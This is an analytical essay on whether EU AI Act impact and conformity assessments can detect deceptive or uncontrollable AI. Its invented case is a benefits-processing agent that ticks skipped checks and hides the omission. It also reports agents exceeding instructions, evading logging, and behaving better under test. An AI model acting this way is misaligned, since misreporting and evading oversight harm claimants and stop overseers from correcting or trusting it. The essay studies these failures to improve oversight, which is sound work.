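# Can rights-based impact assessments detect loss-of-control and deceptive AI risks?

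## The risks, the assessments and what it means to detect

A rights-based impact assessment is a structured study, made before or during use, of how an AI system may affect people's fundamental or human rights. A bank or government office that plans to use an AI system works out whom it could harm, how badly, and what staff would do about it. Typical concerns are biased hiring tools and wrongly refused loans. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires certain users of "high-risk" systems to carry out this kind of study. It also requires other checks before sale and during use.

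AI researchers, and some of the companies that build the most capable models, also worry about systems that mislead the people in charge of them, sabotage their assigned work, or escape human control. These risks have their own literature and tests. It is an open question whether a rights-based assessment would detect such a system. The answer depends partly on the law (who must assess what, and when) and partly on how the behaviour appears.

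The Act assigns duties by role, using definitions in Article 3, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces in its current form. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, except for private non-professional use. The intended purpose is the use the provider describes for the system in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Most high-risk duties are based on the intended purpose. No provider will list deceiving the user as an intended purpose, so an assessor who only follows the documentation has no particular reason to look for deception.

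### Four kinds of behaviour

Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. For example, an agent (a model that acts through software tools as well as producing text) might copy itself to outside servers and keep running after its operator has cancelled it.

Definitions of loss of control differ in how severe the loss must be. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which guides providers on their duties under the Act, refers to people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is stricter, referring to systems outside human control with "no clear path to regaining control". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, describe a coding system that wiped a company's production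 database although its user had told it to change nothing. The Code's definition arguably covers this case, but the Singapore Consensus definition does not, because people easily regained control.

Stix and colleagues therefore propose three degrees of loss of control. "Deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is hard to stop, perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and total, as in human extinction. They place the line between the first two at about $1.4 billion of economic damage, but warn that none of their boundaries is exact. Someone assessing one system in one office will mostly encounter deviation, if they encounter any loss of control.

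People can also lose control more slowly. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, distinguish active loss of control, where a system works around or against its overseers, from passive loss of control, where people hand over decisions until these become too complex or opaque to supervise. An office whose staff approve whatever the software proposes is drifting into passive loss of control without any deception.

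A model schemes when it covertly pursues an aim its developers or users did not give it. For example, a coding agent schemes if it deletes files against orders to finish a job and then reports that the files were never there. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) divide scheming into misalignment and covertness, and call behaviour with only one of them "scheming-related". *SchemeArena* (2026), a stress test for agents, gives its human annotators a narrower definition, in which the hidden aim must be a long-term one of self-protection or gaining power. The wider definition is more useful for oversight, because a supervisor needs to know about a concealed aim even when it is petty.

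Sabotage is a model's deliberate undermining of the work, tests or decisions it is meant to support, for instance when a model helping to write a safety test quietly makes the test easier to pass. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, builds its scenarios in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) around a similar threat, in which a model working as a research assistant inside an AI company spoils the company's safety research. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on its Claude Opus 4.6 model also counts inadvertent tampering, but only where the tampering raises the risk of a later catastrophe. One of the report's eight main pathways is "decision sabotage within major governments", which covers public administration, though at a far higher level than a local claims office. In its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025), Anthropic wrote that it expects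 loss of control to come about through incidents of sabotage, so sabotage is worth catching in order to prevent loss of control.

Oversight evasion is behaviour by which a model avoids being seen, corrected or stopped by its supervisors. For example, an agent evades oversight if it switches off logging before taking a forbidden step. It need not have a larger aim, and may do this only because logging interferes with its task.

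The evidence that real systems do these things is disputed. Uuk and colleagues rated 19 experimental studies of eight properties that would help a system escape control, including strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication. Three of the researchers separately scored each study on whether it measured what it set out to measure, covered the whole property, and produced a result that would carry over to real use. Their overall verdict of "weakly plausible" is a grade for the evidence, not an estimate of probability. Strategic deception had the broadest support, while the two studies of autonomous replication had opposite results. No study scored high on carrying over to real use, which Uuk and colleagues treat as a fault in the tests rather than a reason for reassurance. Their review covers models only up to mid-2025.

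### An invented case

A public benefits agency receives several thousand claims a week for disability support. It buys an AI agent from a software company, which built the agent on an AI laboratory's general-purpose language model. The software company is the system's provider, the laboratory is the model's provider, and the agency is the deployer. According to the documentation, the agent's intended purpose is to sort claims by urgency and summarize each one for a case officer, who decides it.

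The agent has to run six checks on each claim, including querying the tax register and reading the medical evidence. The attachments are long, and the agent's instructions set a target for claims per hour. On some files, the agent marks the medical check as complete without opening the evidence, puts the claim in the low-priority queue, and writes a summary that looks like every other. The case officer sees all six checks marked as complete, and a claimant who should have had money within days waits for months.

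This case is minor under the definitions above. The agency can switch the agent off at any time, so it is deviation at most. Under the guide in *SchemeArena* it is not scheming, because the agent is not seeking power or protecting itself, but it is scheming under the definition of Shaffer Shane and colleagues, provided that the false ticks serve to conceal the skipped work. The case also raises an ordinary rights issue, because a person entitled to public support does not get it on time, and someone could find that delay without ever finding the concealment.

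### Deception, error and misuse

The false tick alone does not prove deception. Suppose the document reader crashed and returned a blank page, and the agent treated it as a file with nothing of note. The claimant suffers the same harm, but the agent has hidden nothing. Or suppose a manager who was behind on the target instructed the agent to tick the box regardless. Then the manager is using the agent to deceive the case officer.

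*AI Deception* (2025), a survey of the field, distinguishes deception from hallucination (a model's confident production of false content) by whether the behaviour is strategic. A false output counts as deception when it works to shape someone's beliefs in a way that serves the system's objective. Uneven performance on unfamiliar inputs, or at the edge of a model's ability, need not count. The test relies on patterns of behaviour and doesn't require a theory of the machine's mind. In the benefits case, false ticks scattered at random would suggest a fault, while false ticks clustered on files no auditor will sample would suggest deception. Deception would also be suggested if the agent recorded the skipped check in its working notes and then left it out of the summary.

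The distinction is hard to draw at scale, as Shaffer Shane and colleagues found when they searched for real cases on the social network X. They collected about 3.4 million posts from October 2025 to March 2026. A cheap language model cut these to 183,420 that might show an AI system acting deceptively or against its user's wishes. A stronger model then scored each from 0 to 9, with instructions to "default to mundane error" when in doubt and to mark down jokes, promotions and behaviour that the prompt itself might explain. Only 895 posts scored at least 5, and removing duplicates left 698 incidents. Of those, 516 scored exactly 5, which allows for partial evidence or minor behaviour, one scored 8 and none scored 9. The 698 also include cases that showed only misalignment or only covertness. The study is therefore decent evidence that such behaviour happens outside laboratories, but much weaker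 evidence of how often full scheming occurs.

Both literatures treat misuse by people separately. Anthropic excludes from its sabotage report any threat that stems mainly from people's harmful intentions. The Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. At the benefits agency, the agent skips its checks while staff use it exactly as the provider intended, so a search for misuse would not find the problem.

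### Two families of assessment

One group of assessments consists of legal procedures that start from people's rights and a system's use. Under the AI Act, certain deployers of high-risk systems must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). Before that, the provider puts the system through a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Providers usually do this check themselves. After the sale, the provider carries out post-market monitoring, collecting and reviewing experience from the system's use to spot anything that needs correcting. All three procedures concern a particular system in a particular setting.

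The other family consists of technical evaluations, which start from the model. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, testers push a model to do its best at a harmful task to learn whether it can do it. In an alignment test, also called a propensity test, they give the model a chance to act harmfully or deceptively and watch whether it does. The Singapore Consensus describes propensity research as the study of how often and why systems use abilities that undermine control. AI laboratories and government institutes run most of these tests, often before anyone has decided what the model will be used for.

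European law includes both kinds of assessment. Article 55 of the AI Act adds separate duties for providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, the most capable class. The Code of Practice names loss of control as one of four systemic risks that these providers have to assess.

### Four questions for any procedure

An assessment detects a behaviour only when someone who is able to act learns that this system does it, or probably would. Writing "the system may mislead its operator" on a form is not enough, because an assessor can do that without learning anything about the system. Four conditions must hold for detection, and a procedure that fails one of them misses the behaviour however well it does on the rest.

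The first condition is scope, meaning that the procedure must apply to the system at its current stage. Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research, testing and development done before a system or model goes on the market or into service, but the Act still covers testing in real-world conditions. This boundary matters for the 2026 incidents, in which models under test broke into outside organisations.

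Even a procedure that applies may fail at elicitation, which means bringing out something a system does not show by default. For example, testing the benefits agent on ten sample claims with short attachments would give it no reason to skip anything. Deception makes elicitation harder, because a model may recognise that it is being evaluated and behave better during the test. Shaffer Shane and colleagues list this first among the limitations of scheming research.

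Access concerns whether the assessor can see enough to recognise the behaviour. The case officer has only the summary and the ticks, while an engineer with the log of tool calls could quickly see that the agent never opened the medical file. Even a model's written reasoning may not be enough, since it can differ from the process that produced the answer.

A finding must also come early enough to act on. A benefits claimant needs it before the rent is due, while a finding about a frontier model may be needed before the developer's own staff start using the model. Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 internally before releasing it to the public, as it does with its other frontier models, so a check at the point of sale would come after that internal use had begun.

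### What applies, and when

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but weeks before then the EU postponed them through its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The current timetable is as follows.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2027 | Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3, for systems under Annex III, which lists sensitive uses such as hiring, credit and public benefits |
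| 2 August 2028 | The same sections for systems under Annex I, which covers AI in products already subject to EU safety law |
| 2 August 2030 | Final date for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including those already in use |

Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III set out how systems are classified as high-risk, the requirements for those systems, and the duties of providers and deployers, including the FRIA. The recitals of the amending regulation attribute the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities and conformity assessment frameworks, which had made compliance more burdensome than lawmakers expected. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) calls the changes more cosmetic than real and thinks they mainly gave the EU more time. She objects that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding,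 so she would be unlikely to welcome extra duties to look for deception.

The powers over general-purpose models kept their original date, according to *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026). The Commission exercises these powers through its AI Office. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the amendment also gives the AI Office sole supervision of AI systems whose provider developed the underlying general-purpose model. The benefits agent falls outside that rule because different companies built the agent and the model.

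As of December 2026, Article 27 has not obliged any deployer to complete an FRIA, so there is no track record of mandatory ones. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* presents the questionnaire as a draft. Judgements about what FRIAs can find therefore have to rest on the legal text, that draft and experience with comparable assessments.

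The wait may be longer for systems already on the market. The high-risk rules apply to a system sold or in service before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. If the software company sells its agent to the benefits agency in autumn 2027 and does not change its design, the agency can run it for nearly three years before the Act requires an FRIA. If the agent first reaches the market in early 2028, the duty applies from the start.

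## Fundamental rights impact assessments

Once the duty applies, the benefits agency will have to complete an FRIA before it first uses its agent. *Article 27* of the EU AI Act sets out who must complete an assessment, what it must contain and who receives the result. The article is about a page long and mostly requires description.

### Who has to do one

Article 27 applies to only some deployers of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III. Public bodies and private companies that provide public services must carry out an FRIA, as must any deployer that uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. A private firm that screens job applicants with AI normally has no such duty, although hiring is on the Annex III list.

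Critical infrastructure is exempt from the FRIA requirement, even when the deployer is a public body. The exemption covers AI used as a safety component in road traffic, important digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. A city water company could put an agent in charge of safety controls without doing an FRIA. The provider would still have its own duties, and other safety law may apply, but Article 27 would not require the company to record who is at risk and how staff would step in. This gap is awkward because a system that resists correction could do far more damage at a waterworks than in a credit department.

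A system can also drop out earlier if its provider decides under Article 6(3) that it is not high-risk despite being in an Annex III area, for example because it only performs "a preparatory task". The software company might argue this for the benefits agent, which sorts and summarizes claims that a case officer then decides. The argument could fail, because the Act rules out this exception for systems that profile people, and ranking disability claims looks a lot like profiling. But the company makes the first decision. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) interviewed people who build and use such systems for *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and some who worked with the same system disagreed about whether it was high-risk.

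### What the assessment contains

The deployer has to describe six things, which Article 27 letters (a) to (f):

- (a) the process in which it will use the system, in line with the intended purpose
- (b) how long and how often it will use the system
- (c) the kinds of people and groups that the use is likely to affect
- (d) the specific risks of harm to those people
- (e) how it will carry out human oversight, according to the instructions for use
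- (f) what it will do if the risks materialise, including internal governance and complaints.

Three of these depend heavily on the provider. The provider's documents define the intended purpose and give the instructions for oversight. The deployer must also identify risks "taking into account the information given by the provider" under Article 13. FRA explains that this information covers the system's accuracy, its performance for particular groups, and conditions of use or foreseeable misuse that could endanger rights. FRA advises deployers to check that they have received all of it. Even with all of it, the benefits agency would not normally learn from the provider what its agent does when attachments are long and the hourly target is tight, unless the provider had tested for that.

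In similar cases, a deployer may rely on an earlier FRIA or on the provider's existing impact assessment. If a second agency buys the same agent, it could reuse the first agency's assessment and repeat any omissions in it.

### After the form is complete

The agency sends its results to the national market surveillance authority, using the official template. Article 27 does not require the authority to approve them, so the agency can start using the agent without waiting for a reply. The agency also enters a summary in a public EU database, unless the system is used in law enforcement, migration, asylum or border control.

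The duty applies to the first use. After that, the deployer must update the assessment if it "considers" that any of the six elements has changed or is out of date. Suppose the AI laboratory replaces the agent's underlying model with a newer one that skips more checks. The process, the claimants and the oversight arrangements look the same, so the agency has no obvious reason to revisit its FRIA.

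The agency will almost certainly also need a data protection impact assessment, because it processes medical records on a large scale. Under the 2024 text of Article 27, which the consultancy DATUREX reproduces, the FRIA had to "complement" that assessment. Since the 2026 amendment, the deployer can refer to the relevant parts of the data protection assessment or copy them into the FRIA. This avoids duplication but may tilt the FRIA towards privacy. A data protection assessment mainly concerns what happens to people's data, so it may miss an agent's failure to open a medical file, which doesn't intrude on the patient's privacy.

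The AI Office has been developing the draft template with FRA's help. The EU AI Act describes a questionnaire that helps deployers comply "in a simplified manner", and the template must now allow cross-references to the data protection assessment. FRA wants the template to cover privacy, non-discrimination and access to a remedy in every case, with further guidance on the rights that matter in each high-risk area. Article 27 does not require the AI Office to include a question about whether the system could conceal its actions.

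### How to score a risk

Article 3(2) of the Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, without specifying how to combine them. This matters for deception, where the harm may be very severe and nobody knows how likely it is. The methods scholars have proposed give different results for such a harm.

*The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) describes a method in which experts rate risks in words rather than numbers. They first rate the probability that something goes wrong, and then the exposure, meaning how much of the group potentially at risk would be affected. A four-by-four table combines these two ratings into a likelihood of low, medium, high or very high. Another table combines the gravity of the harm with the effort needed to reverse it to give the severity. The experts then combine likelihood and severity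 into a separate risk level for each affected right. A good result on one right cannot offset a bad result on another, so a credit-scoring system that discriminates is unacceptable however well it protects personal data.

If a harm is very severe but its probability is unknown, the experts would still have to choose one of the four levels. Mantelero suggests looking at comparable cases and simulating how people will use the system. But there are few cases comparable to an agent concealing skipped work in a benefits office, and a simulation only helps if someone thinks to include long attachments. He also wants experts to record every choice they make when designing the tables, so an outsider could at least see how much depended on their guess.

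Cosentini, Pollicino and colleagues, in *Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence Systems on Fundamental Rights*, do use numbers. Their method, FRIAct, has two parts. The first is a questionnaire on matters such as data, transparency and oversight, which gives an average risk from 1 to 10. Some answers are "blocking" and stop the assessment at once, for instance if nobody can override the system's decisions. The second part is a matrix, in which the assessor rates each affected right from 1 to 10 on the intensity of the harm, the effort of repairing it and its likelihood. Before deployment, the calculation for each right is:

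- severity = (intensity + effort) ÷ 2
- impact = severity × likelihood
- final score = 0.3 × questionnaire result, rescaled to 100, + 0.7 × impact.

A system passes if it scores below 50. It needs mitigation or monitoring if it scores from 50 up to 75, and the deployer has to rethink it if it scores 75 or above. Cosentini and colleagues call the weights arbitrary and offer these thresholds as a starting point.

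They try the method on LoanLens, an invented bank system that combines a credit score with a chatbot. They give a wrongful loan refusal the maximum intensity of 10 for human dignity, because it could badly damage a person's sense of worth. Effort is 2 and likelihood is 1, so severity and impact are both 6. The questionnaire result is 31 out of 100. The final score is 0.3 × 31 + 0.7 × 6 = 13.5, and LoanLens passes easily.

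The table applies the same formula to the worst possible harm, with intensity and effort both at 10 and a likelihood the assessor has to guess. It keeps LoanLens's questionnaire result of 31.

| Guessed likelihood | FRIAct's label | Final score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rare | 16.3 | Passes |
| 5 | Moderate | 44.3 | Passes |
| 6 | Moderate | 51.3 | Needs mitigation or monitoring |
| 10 | Almost certain | 79.3 | Cannot go ahead as planned |

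The guessed likelihood determines the outcome. A catastrophic harm with a likelihood of 2 would score 44 and pass even with the worst possible questionnaire result, as long as no answer was blocking. The assessor would have to describe the bad questionnaire sections in detail, but the score would not require any change.

Cosentini and colleagues give all nine rights in their LoanLens matrix a low likelihood of 1 because a human manager makes every final decision. This treats human oversight as an independent safeguard, but under their design the manager can rely solely on the system's chatbot to find the documents and present the score. If the chatbot left something out, the manager would be in the same position as the case officer at the benefits agency.

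The most recent contribution, *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, August 2026), returns to the word "combination". It finds the obvious reading, expected risk, insufficient. Expected risk multiplies the probability of each harm by its severity and adds up the results, so an extreme harm with a tiny probability can come out as minimal risk. Yet the Act prohibits some practices because of their severity, without first requiring a calculation of how likely the harm is.

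They argue that the Act instead implies a balancing exercise that puts severity first. It weighs the expected risk without regulation, the benefits of the system's purpose, how much regulation would reduce the risk, and what regulation would cost. Putting severity first means checking how bad a harm could be before estimating its probability, so a very severe harm of unknown probability stays in the assessment and becomes a reason to investigate. Of the approaches here, this one suits deception best. However, expected risk is still one of the inputs, so a bad guess can still distort the balance. The argument is also mainly about how the Act classifies systems, and it does not give a benefits agency an assessment form to use.

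Gasiola and colleagues also show how much freedom an assessor has in choosing a probability, including the choice of what to count. Suppose the benefits agent skips one medical check in a thousand and the agency handles 3,000 claims a week. The probability of a skipped check is 0.1 percent for any single claim, but the probability of at least one in a week is about 95 percent. Both figures are correct, so an agency that wanted a low score could report the first.

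Assessors also have to choose how to estimate the probability of a harm that nobody has yet observed. If the agency tries ten sample claims and sees no skipped checks, one statistical approach gives a probability of zero. A cautious assessor could instead use the upper 95 percent confidence limit, which is about 26 percent for no failures in ten. Even that figure assumes that the agent handles real claims the same way as test claims. Gasiola and colleagues warn that the first approach rewards providers and deployers for collecting little data, and they call this kind of manoeuvre "risk hacking". They recommend giving estimates under several interpretations. For hidden behaviour, that would be more honest than giving a single number.

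### What organisations do now

FRA held 38 interviews between summer 2024 and early 2025 about AI systems in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. Eleven were with providers, ten with deployers, five with organisations that were both, and twelve with experts. The systems were in the areas of asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits. FRA also sought the views of 18 members of the public in small groups and short interviews.

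None of the providers or deployers assessed fundamental rights in a structured way. They mostly looked at data protection, technical performance, and legal or business risk, and some also tested for bias. Many assessments were informal. One organisation that used AI to search for information on asylum seekers' countries of origin said it was an "unspoken premise" that the system did not compromise people's rights.

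The public benefits interviews are closest to the invented case. One of the systems transcribed and summarized conversations between applicants and case workers. Five of the eight providers and deployers in this area raised bias without prompting, and five raised privacy or data protection. One mentioned loss of income, but none named the right to social security and social assistance, which is at stake when a disability claim is placed in the wrong queue.

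Interviewees relied heavily on human oversight to reduce risk. FRA warns that oversight may not work where staff trust the system too much or do not know how it behaves in practice. In most cases FRA could not establish why an organisation had chosen a particular safeguard, or whether anyone had tested it.

This is a small study and FRA does not present it as representative. The interviews took place before any FRIA duty applied, so they can't show how well mandatory FRIAs will work. Several interviewees asked for a template or questionnaire, and they may well do better once they have one. But FRA also cites a pilot of the Dutch government's own rights assessment for algorithms, in which some public bodies lacked the expertise to carry it out, a problem that a template would not solve. The study was not designed to examine deception, but organisations that overlook the most relevant right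 are unlikely to find a concealed behaviour that nobody has asked them about.

### HUDERIA

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has a broader method, HUDERIA, for assessing AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its Committee on Artificial Intelligence adopted HUDERIA in November 2024. The method accompanies a treaty on AI that the EU signed in September 2024. The treaty covers activities across the whole AI life cycle.

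Organisations outside Article 27's list of deployers can also use HUDERIA. A software company could use it while designing the benefits agent, the water company could use it despite the critical infrastructure exemption, and an AI laboratory could use it before releasing a model. HUDERIA therefore has a much better chance of being applied to a risky system early. However, it is not binding, so an organisation that would rather not look for risks can choose not to use it.

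HUDERIA also gives severity more weight than likelihood. Gasiola and colleagues cite the 2024 method to support their view that probability is usually secondary when a system interferes with rights. An earlier proposal by Britain's Alan Turing Institute added a severity score of up to six points to a likelihood score of up to four. A catastrophic harm would therefore keep its six points however unlikely it seemed, whereas multiplying severity by a low likelihood would shrink the score.

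Mantelero criticises the Turing Institute's proposal for not justifying this weighting. He also objects to its fixed bands for the number of people affected. If a health system discriminated against all 5,000 people with a rare disease, the harm would fall in the lowest band. The harm from the skipped medical checks could also fall in that band if they affected only a few hundred claimants. These criticisms are of the earlier proposal and may not apply to the method the Council of Europe adopted.

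HUDERIA could therefore lead an assessor to list deception as a risk sooner than an FRIA would. The assessor would still need evidence of how a particular system behaves to find out whether it deceives anyone.

### The benefits agency fills in its FRIA

The table shows roughly what the agency might write if it did the assessment conscientiously, using the provider's documents and its own knowledge of the office.

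| Part of the FRIA | The agency's answer | Would this expose the skipped checks? |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Process and purpose | The agent sorts claims by urgency and summarizes them for a case officer | No, because this is how the agent should work |
| (b) Period and frequency | Daily use on several thousand claims a week | No, but it shows that even a rare fault would affect people regularly |
| (c) People affected | Disability claimants, including people with long or complicated medical histories | No, but it suggests which files to examine |
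| (d) Specific risks | A wrong priority could delay support, and the ranking could be biased | No, it identifies the harm without the hidden cause |
| (e) Human oversight | A case officer reads each summary and decides the claim | Only if someone compares summaries with the original files and the agent's logs |
| (f) Response to harm | Claimants can complain, and a manager can suspend the agent | Possibly later, if someone traces a complaint back to the logs |

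If the agency only writes descriptions, none of its answers will reveal the skipped checks. Part (e) is the most useful, because it could lead the agency to ask how a case officer would know that a tick was false. The officer would not know. That finding would be valuable and could lead the agency to give officers access to the logs. But it would be about the office, and the agency would still not know whether the agent skips checks.

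The agency could find out by running a pilot and comparing the ticks with the record of which files the agent opened. Its chance of catching a skipped check would depend on which files it sampled. If the agent skips the medical check on one in ten files with long attachments, a random sample of 50 such files has a 99.5 percent chance of including at least one skipped check. If the agency samples 50 files from all claims, and the overall rate is one in a thousand, the chance falls to about 5 percent. Part (c) could help by directing attention to people with long medical histories. An agency is free to do all this as part of its FRIA, but Article 27 does not require it to.

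Part (f) works differently. A claimant who has waited for months complains, and a member of staff opens the file to find the cause of the delay. The medical evidence shows an urgent case, but the summary does not mention it. If the staff member then checks the logs, they will find the false tick. If the agency instead apologises, pays the claimant and closes the complaint, it has dealt with the rights problem but learned nothing about the agent.

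### The case for FRIAs

Defenders of FRIAs can fairly reply that laboratory tests also miss things. A laboratory might test whether a model lies under pressure without knowing about the benefits agency's hourly target, long attachments or overworked case officers. Claimants can report late payments without understanding AI deception, and a cluster of complaints from people with long medical files could reveal a pattern that nobody had thought to test for.

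Examining human oversight closely could also reveal passive loss of control, for instance if case officers approve summaries because they have no time to read the files. Tests of the model alone cannot detect this because it depends on staff workload and habits. An FRIA is well placed to find it, provided the assessor watches people at work rather than just copying the oversight instructions.

FRIAs can also be useful because they make an organisation stop and consider fundamental rights. An employment expert told FRA that nobody seemed to have asked about these rights in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which involved an AI system. The expert thought that people who had asked would probably have decided not to go ahead. This is one person's view in hindsight, but it is plausible. A guide to FRIAs from the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and the Danish Institute for Human Rights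 aims to make the assessments a meaningful part of governance rather than a formality, according to CADE's *ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights publish guide*.

But this defence relies on consultation and expertise, which Article 27 does little to secure. Mantelero notes that the European Parliament wanted deployers to involve affected groups as far as possible. In the final Act, only a recital mentions this, saying that deployers "could involve" such groups where appropriate. An agency can therefore complete an FRIA without consulting any claimants. Mantelero also thinks that a good assessment needs experts who know the field and can go beyond a standard checklist, and many small agencies will struggle to provide them.

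Complaints have their own limits. One member of the public in Spain, discussing a police system they had not known about, asked FRA's interviewers, "how am I going to know how to complain?" A benefits claimant would have the same difficulty, since a letter about a delay need not mention that an AI agent skipped the medical evidence. Some of the behaviour that worries AI researchers also has no obvious complainant. If a model quietly weakens a safety test inside an AI company, members of the public will see no effect that would prompt them to complain.

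The defence is therefore convincing for harms to identifiable people who can notice them. It is much weaker for a system that hides its behaviour from its developers, or that does no visible harm until it is hard to stop.

### Scope, elicitation, access and timing

An FRIA would probably cover the benefits agent, but Article 27 does not require one in many of the settings that matter most for loss of control. The article does not apply to an AI laboratory that uses a new model for its own research, because the laboratory is not a public body deploying an Annex III system. For the same reason, it does not apply to most private companies that give agents access to their software and accounts.

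The assessment is weakest at elicitation, because the deployer can complete all six parts without running the system. A pilot with difficult files would help reveal ordinary faults and careless shortcuts. It would be less reliable for detecting a model that recognises a test and behaves better during it, and a benefits agency is unlikely to have staff who could check for that.

As the deployer, the agency can observe its own staff, read complaints and compare files with whatever logs the agent provides, which is enough to catch the false ticks. It usually cannot examine the underlying model or see how the laboratory tested it. FRA explains that Article 77 of the Act lets public bodies that protect fundamental rights obtain documents the Act requires and, in certain situations, ask the market surveillance authority to organise technical testing. These powers could uncover much more than the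 FRIA, but such a body first needs a reason to suspect the system, as well as the money and expertise to investigate it.

The agency has to finish the FRIA before first use. This timing helps prevent foreseeable harm, but it is poor for discovering hidden behaviour because the agency has no live cases to examine yet. Evidence from complaints arrives later, and if the agency connects a complaint to a false tick, it would then have to update its list of risks. It could still pay the claimant what they were owed at that point, but it would have far fewer options if the agent had copied itself to outside servers.

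## Conformity assessment before a system is sold

The software company must complete a conformity assessment under Article 43 of the AI Act before it can sell the benefits agent. The Act's requirements for high-risk systems include testing, so a provider has to run its system, whereas a deployer can fill in an FRIA without doing so. However, the tests mainly have to show that the system does its intended job well enough.

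### Two routes

Annex VI of the Act, in the consolidated text from Osborne Clarke, describes a route called internal control, which the provider carries out alone. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17, examines the technical documentation to judge whether the AI system complies, and then checks that its development process and arrangements for monitoring after sale match that documentation. None of these steps involves running the system, because the provider should have tested it already. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity under its "sole responsibility" and adds the CE marking.

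Under the other route, in Annex VII, an independent organisation approved by a national authority, called a notified body, reviews the quality management system and the technical documentation. It can ask for further tests, and if it is not satisfied with the provider's tests, it must run adequate tests itself. It can also examine the trained model, including its parameters, but only after it has exhausted other reasonable means. Later it carries out periodic audits, in which it may test the system again.

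| Type of system | Route |
|---|---|
| Biometric systems (Annex III, point 1) | Either route if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications; otherwise a notified body |
| Other Annex III uses, including public benefits, hiring, credit and critical infrastructure | Internal control |
| AI in products under Annex I, Section A, such as medical devices | The procedure in the product's own safety law, with the AI Act's requirements added |

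Most Annex III systems therefore reach the market without an outside check. The Commission can extend the notified-body route to more of them under Article 43(6), but it has to consider how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

Internal control has one advantage for finding hidden behaviour. The software company can run its agent thousands of times, change the instructions and read every log, while a notified body would see the agent only briefly. But the company loses money if it finds a serious problem. An outside body could insist on a test that the company had not thought of or had preferred not to run, though it would be no better than the company at catching a model that behaves well in every test.

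### What the requirements would show

**Risk management (Article 9).** The provider must identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, take measures against them and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Before sale, it must test the system "against prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. Fixing the threshold in advance stops a provider from lowering it after a bad result, but the provider can still choose a metric that does not detect the problem.

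Suppose the software company requires the agent to complete all six checks on at least 99 percent of claims, and tests it on 1,000 old claims. Ten of them have long attachments, and the agent skips the medical check on one in ten such claims. It will skip about one check, score 99.9 percent and pass. If the company counts the checks the agent ticks as done, the score is 100 percent, because the agent also ticks the one it skipped. A model that recognises the test and behaves well during it would pass by either measure, so a probabilistic threshold is informative only if the system behaves the same way in use as in the test.

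**Logging (Article 12).** A high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life, including events that help to identify risks. This requirement is one of the more promising for catching concealment, because logging continues after the sale and the requirement applies to the software around the model, so a model cannot satisfy it by behaving well. But the Act lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification. The benefits agent's log could therefore include every file the agent opened, or only the six ticks, which would repeat the false log.

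**Human oversight (Article 14).** The provider describes the oversight measures and assesses the technical tools that support them. The people overseeing the system must be able to spot anomalies, override outputs and interrupt the system with a "stop" button or something similar. A cooperative model would pass a demonstration of these measures, but Article 14 does not expressly require a test of whether an agent would still stop when stopping prevented it from finishing its task. A strict assessor could still fail the benefits agent, because a case officer who sees only ticks and summaries cannot spot a skipped check.

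**Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15).** The provider must declare accuracy levels in the instructions for use and make the system as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Robustness tests with damaged or unusually long documents might expose a false tick by accident. The cybersecurity rules are aimed at unauthorised third parties who try to alter the system, for instance by poisoning its training data, and not at an agent that causes harm without an attacker. A model whose rare failures barely affected its accuracy score would pass, as would a well-behaved one.

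Article 17 requires a quality management system with written policies on thirteen subjects, including when the company tests its systems and who is accountable for the results. These policies are evidence about the company, so they would be the same whether or not its model was deceptive. Good procedures can still help indirectly. If the software company's policy is to investigate every failed test run, an engineer would look into the one claim in 1,000 where the agent skipped a check, even though the agent had passed overall.

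**The technical file (Annex IV).** The file contains signed test reports, a description of the risk management system and a justification of the performance metrics. It must also describe what the system is "designed to optimise for" and its "foreseeable unintended outcomes". A careful reader of the benefits agent's file could compare the hourly target with the length of some attachments and ask whether the agent cuts corners. Under internal control, nobody outside the company has to read the file before the sale, although authorities can request it for ten years afterwards. If a model behaved well in testing, its test reports would be clean, and only the design information would give a careful reader reason for suspicion.

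### Is deception a foreseeable risk?

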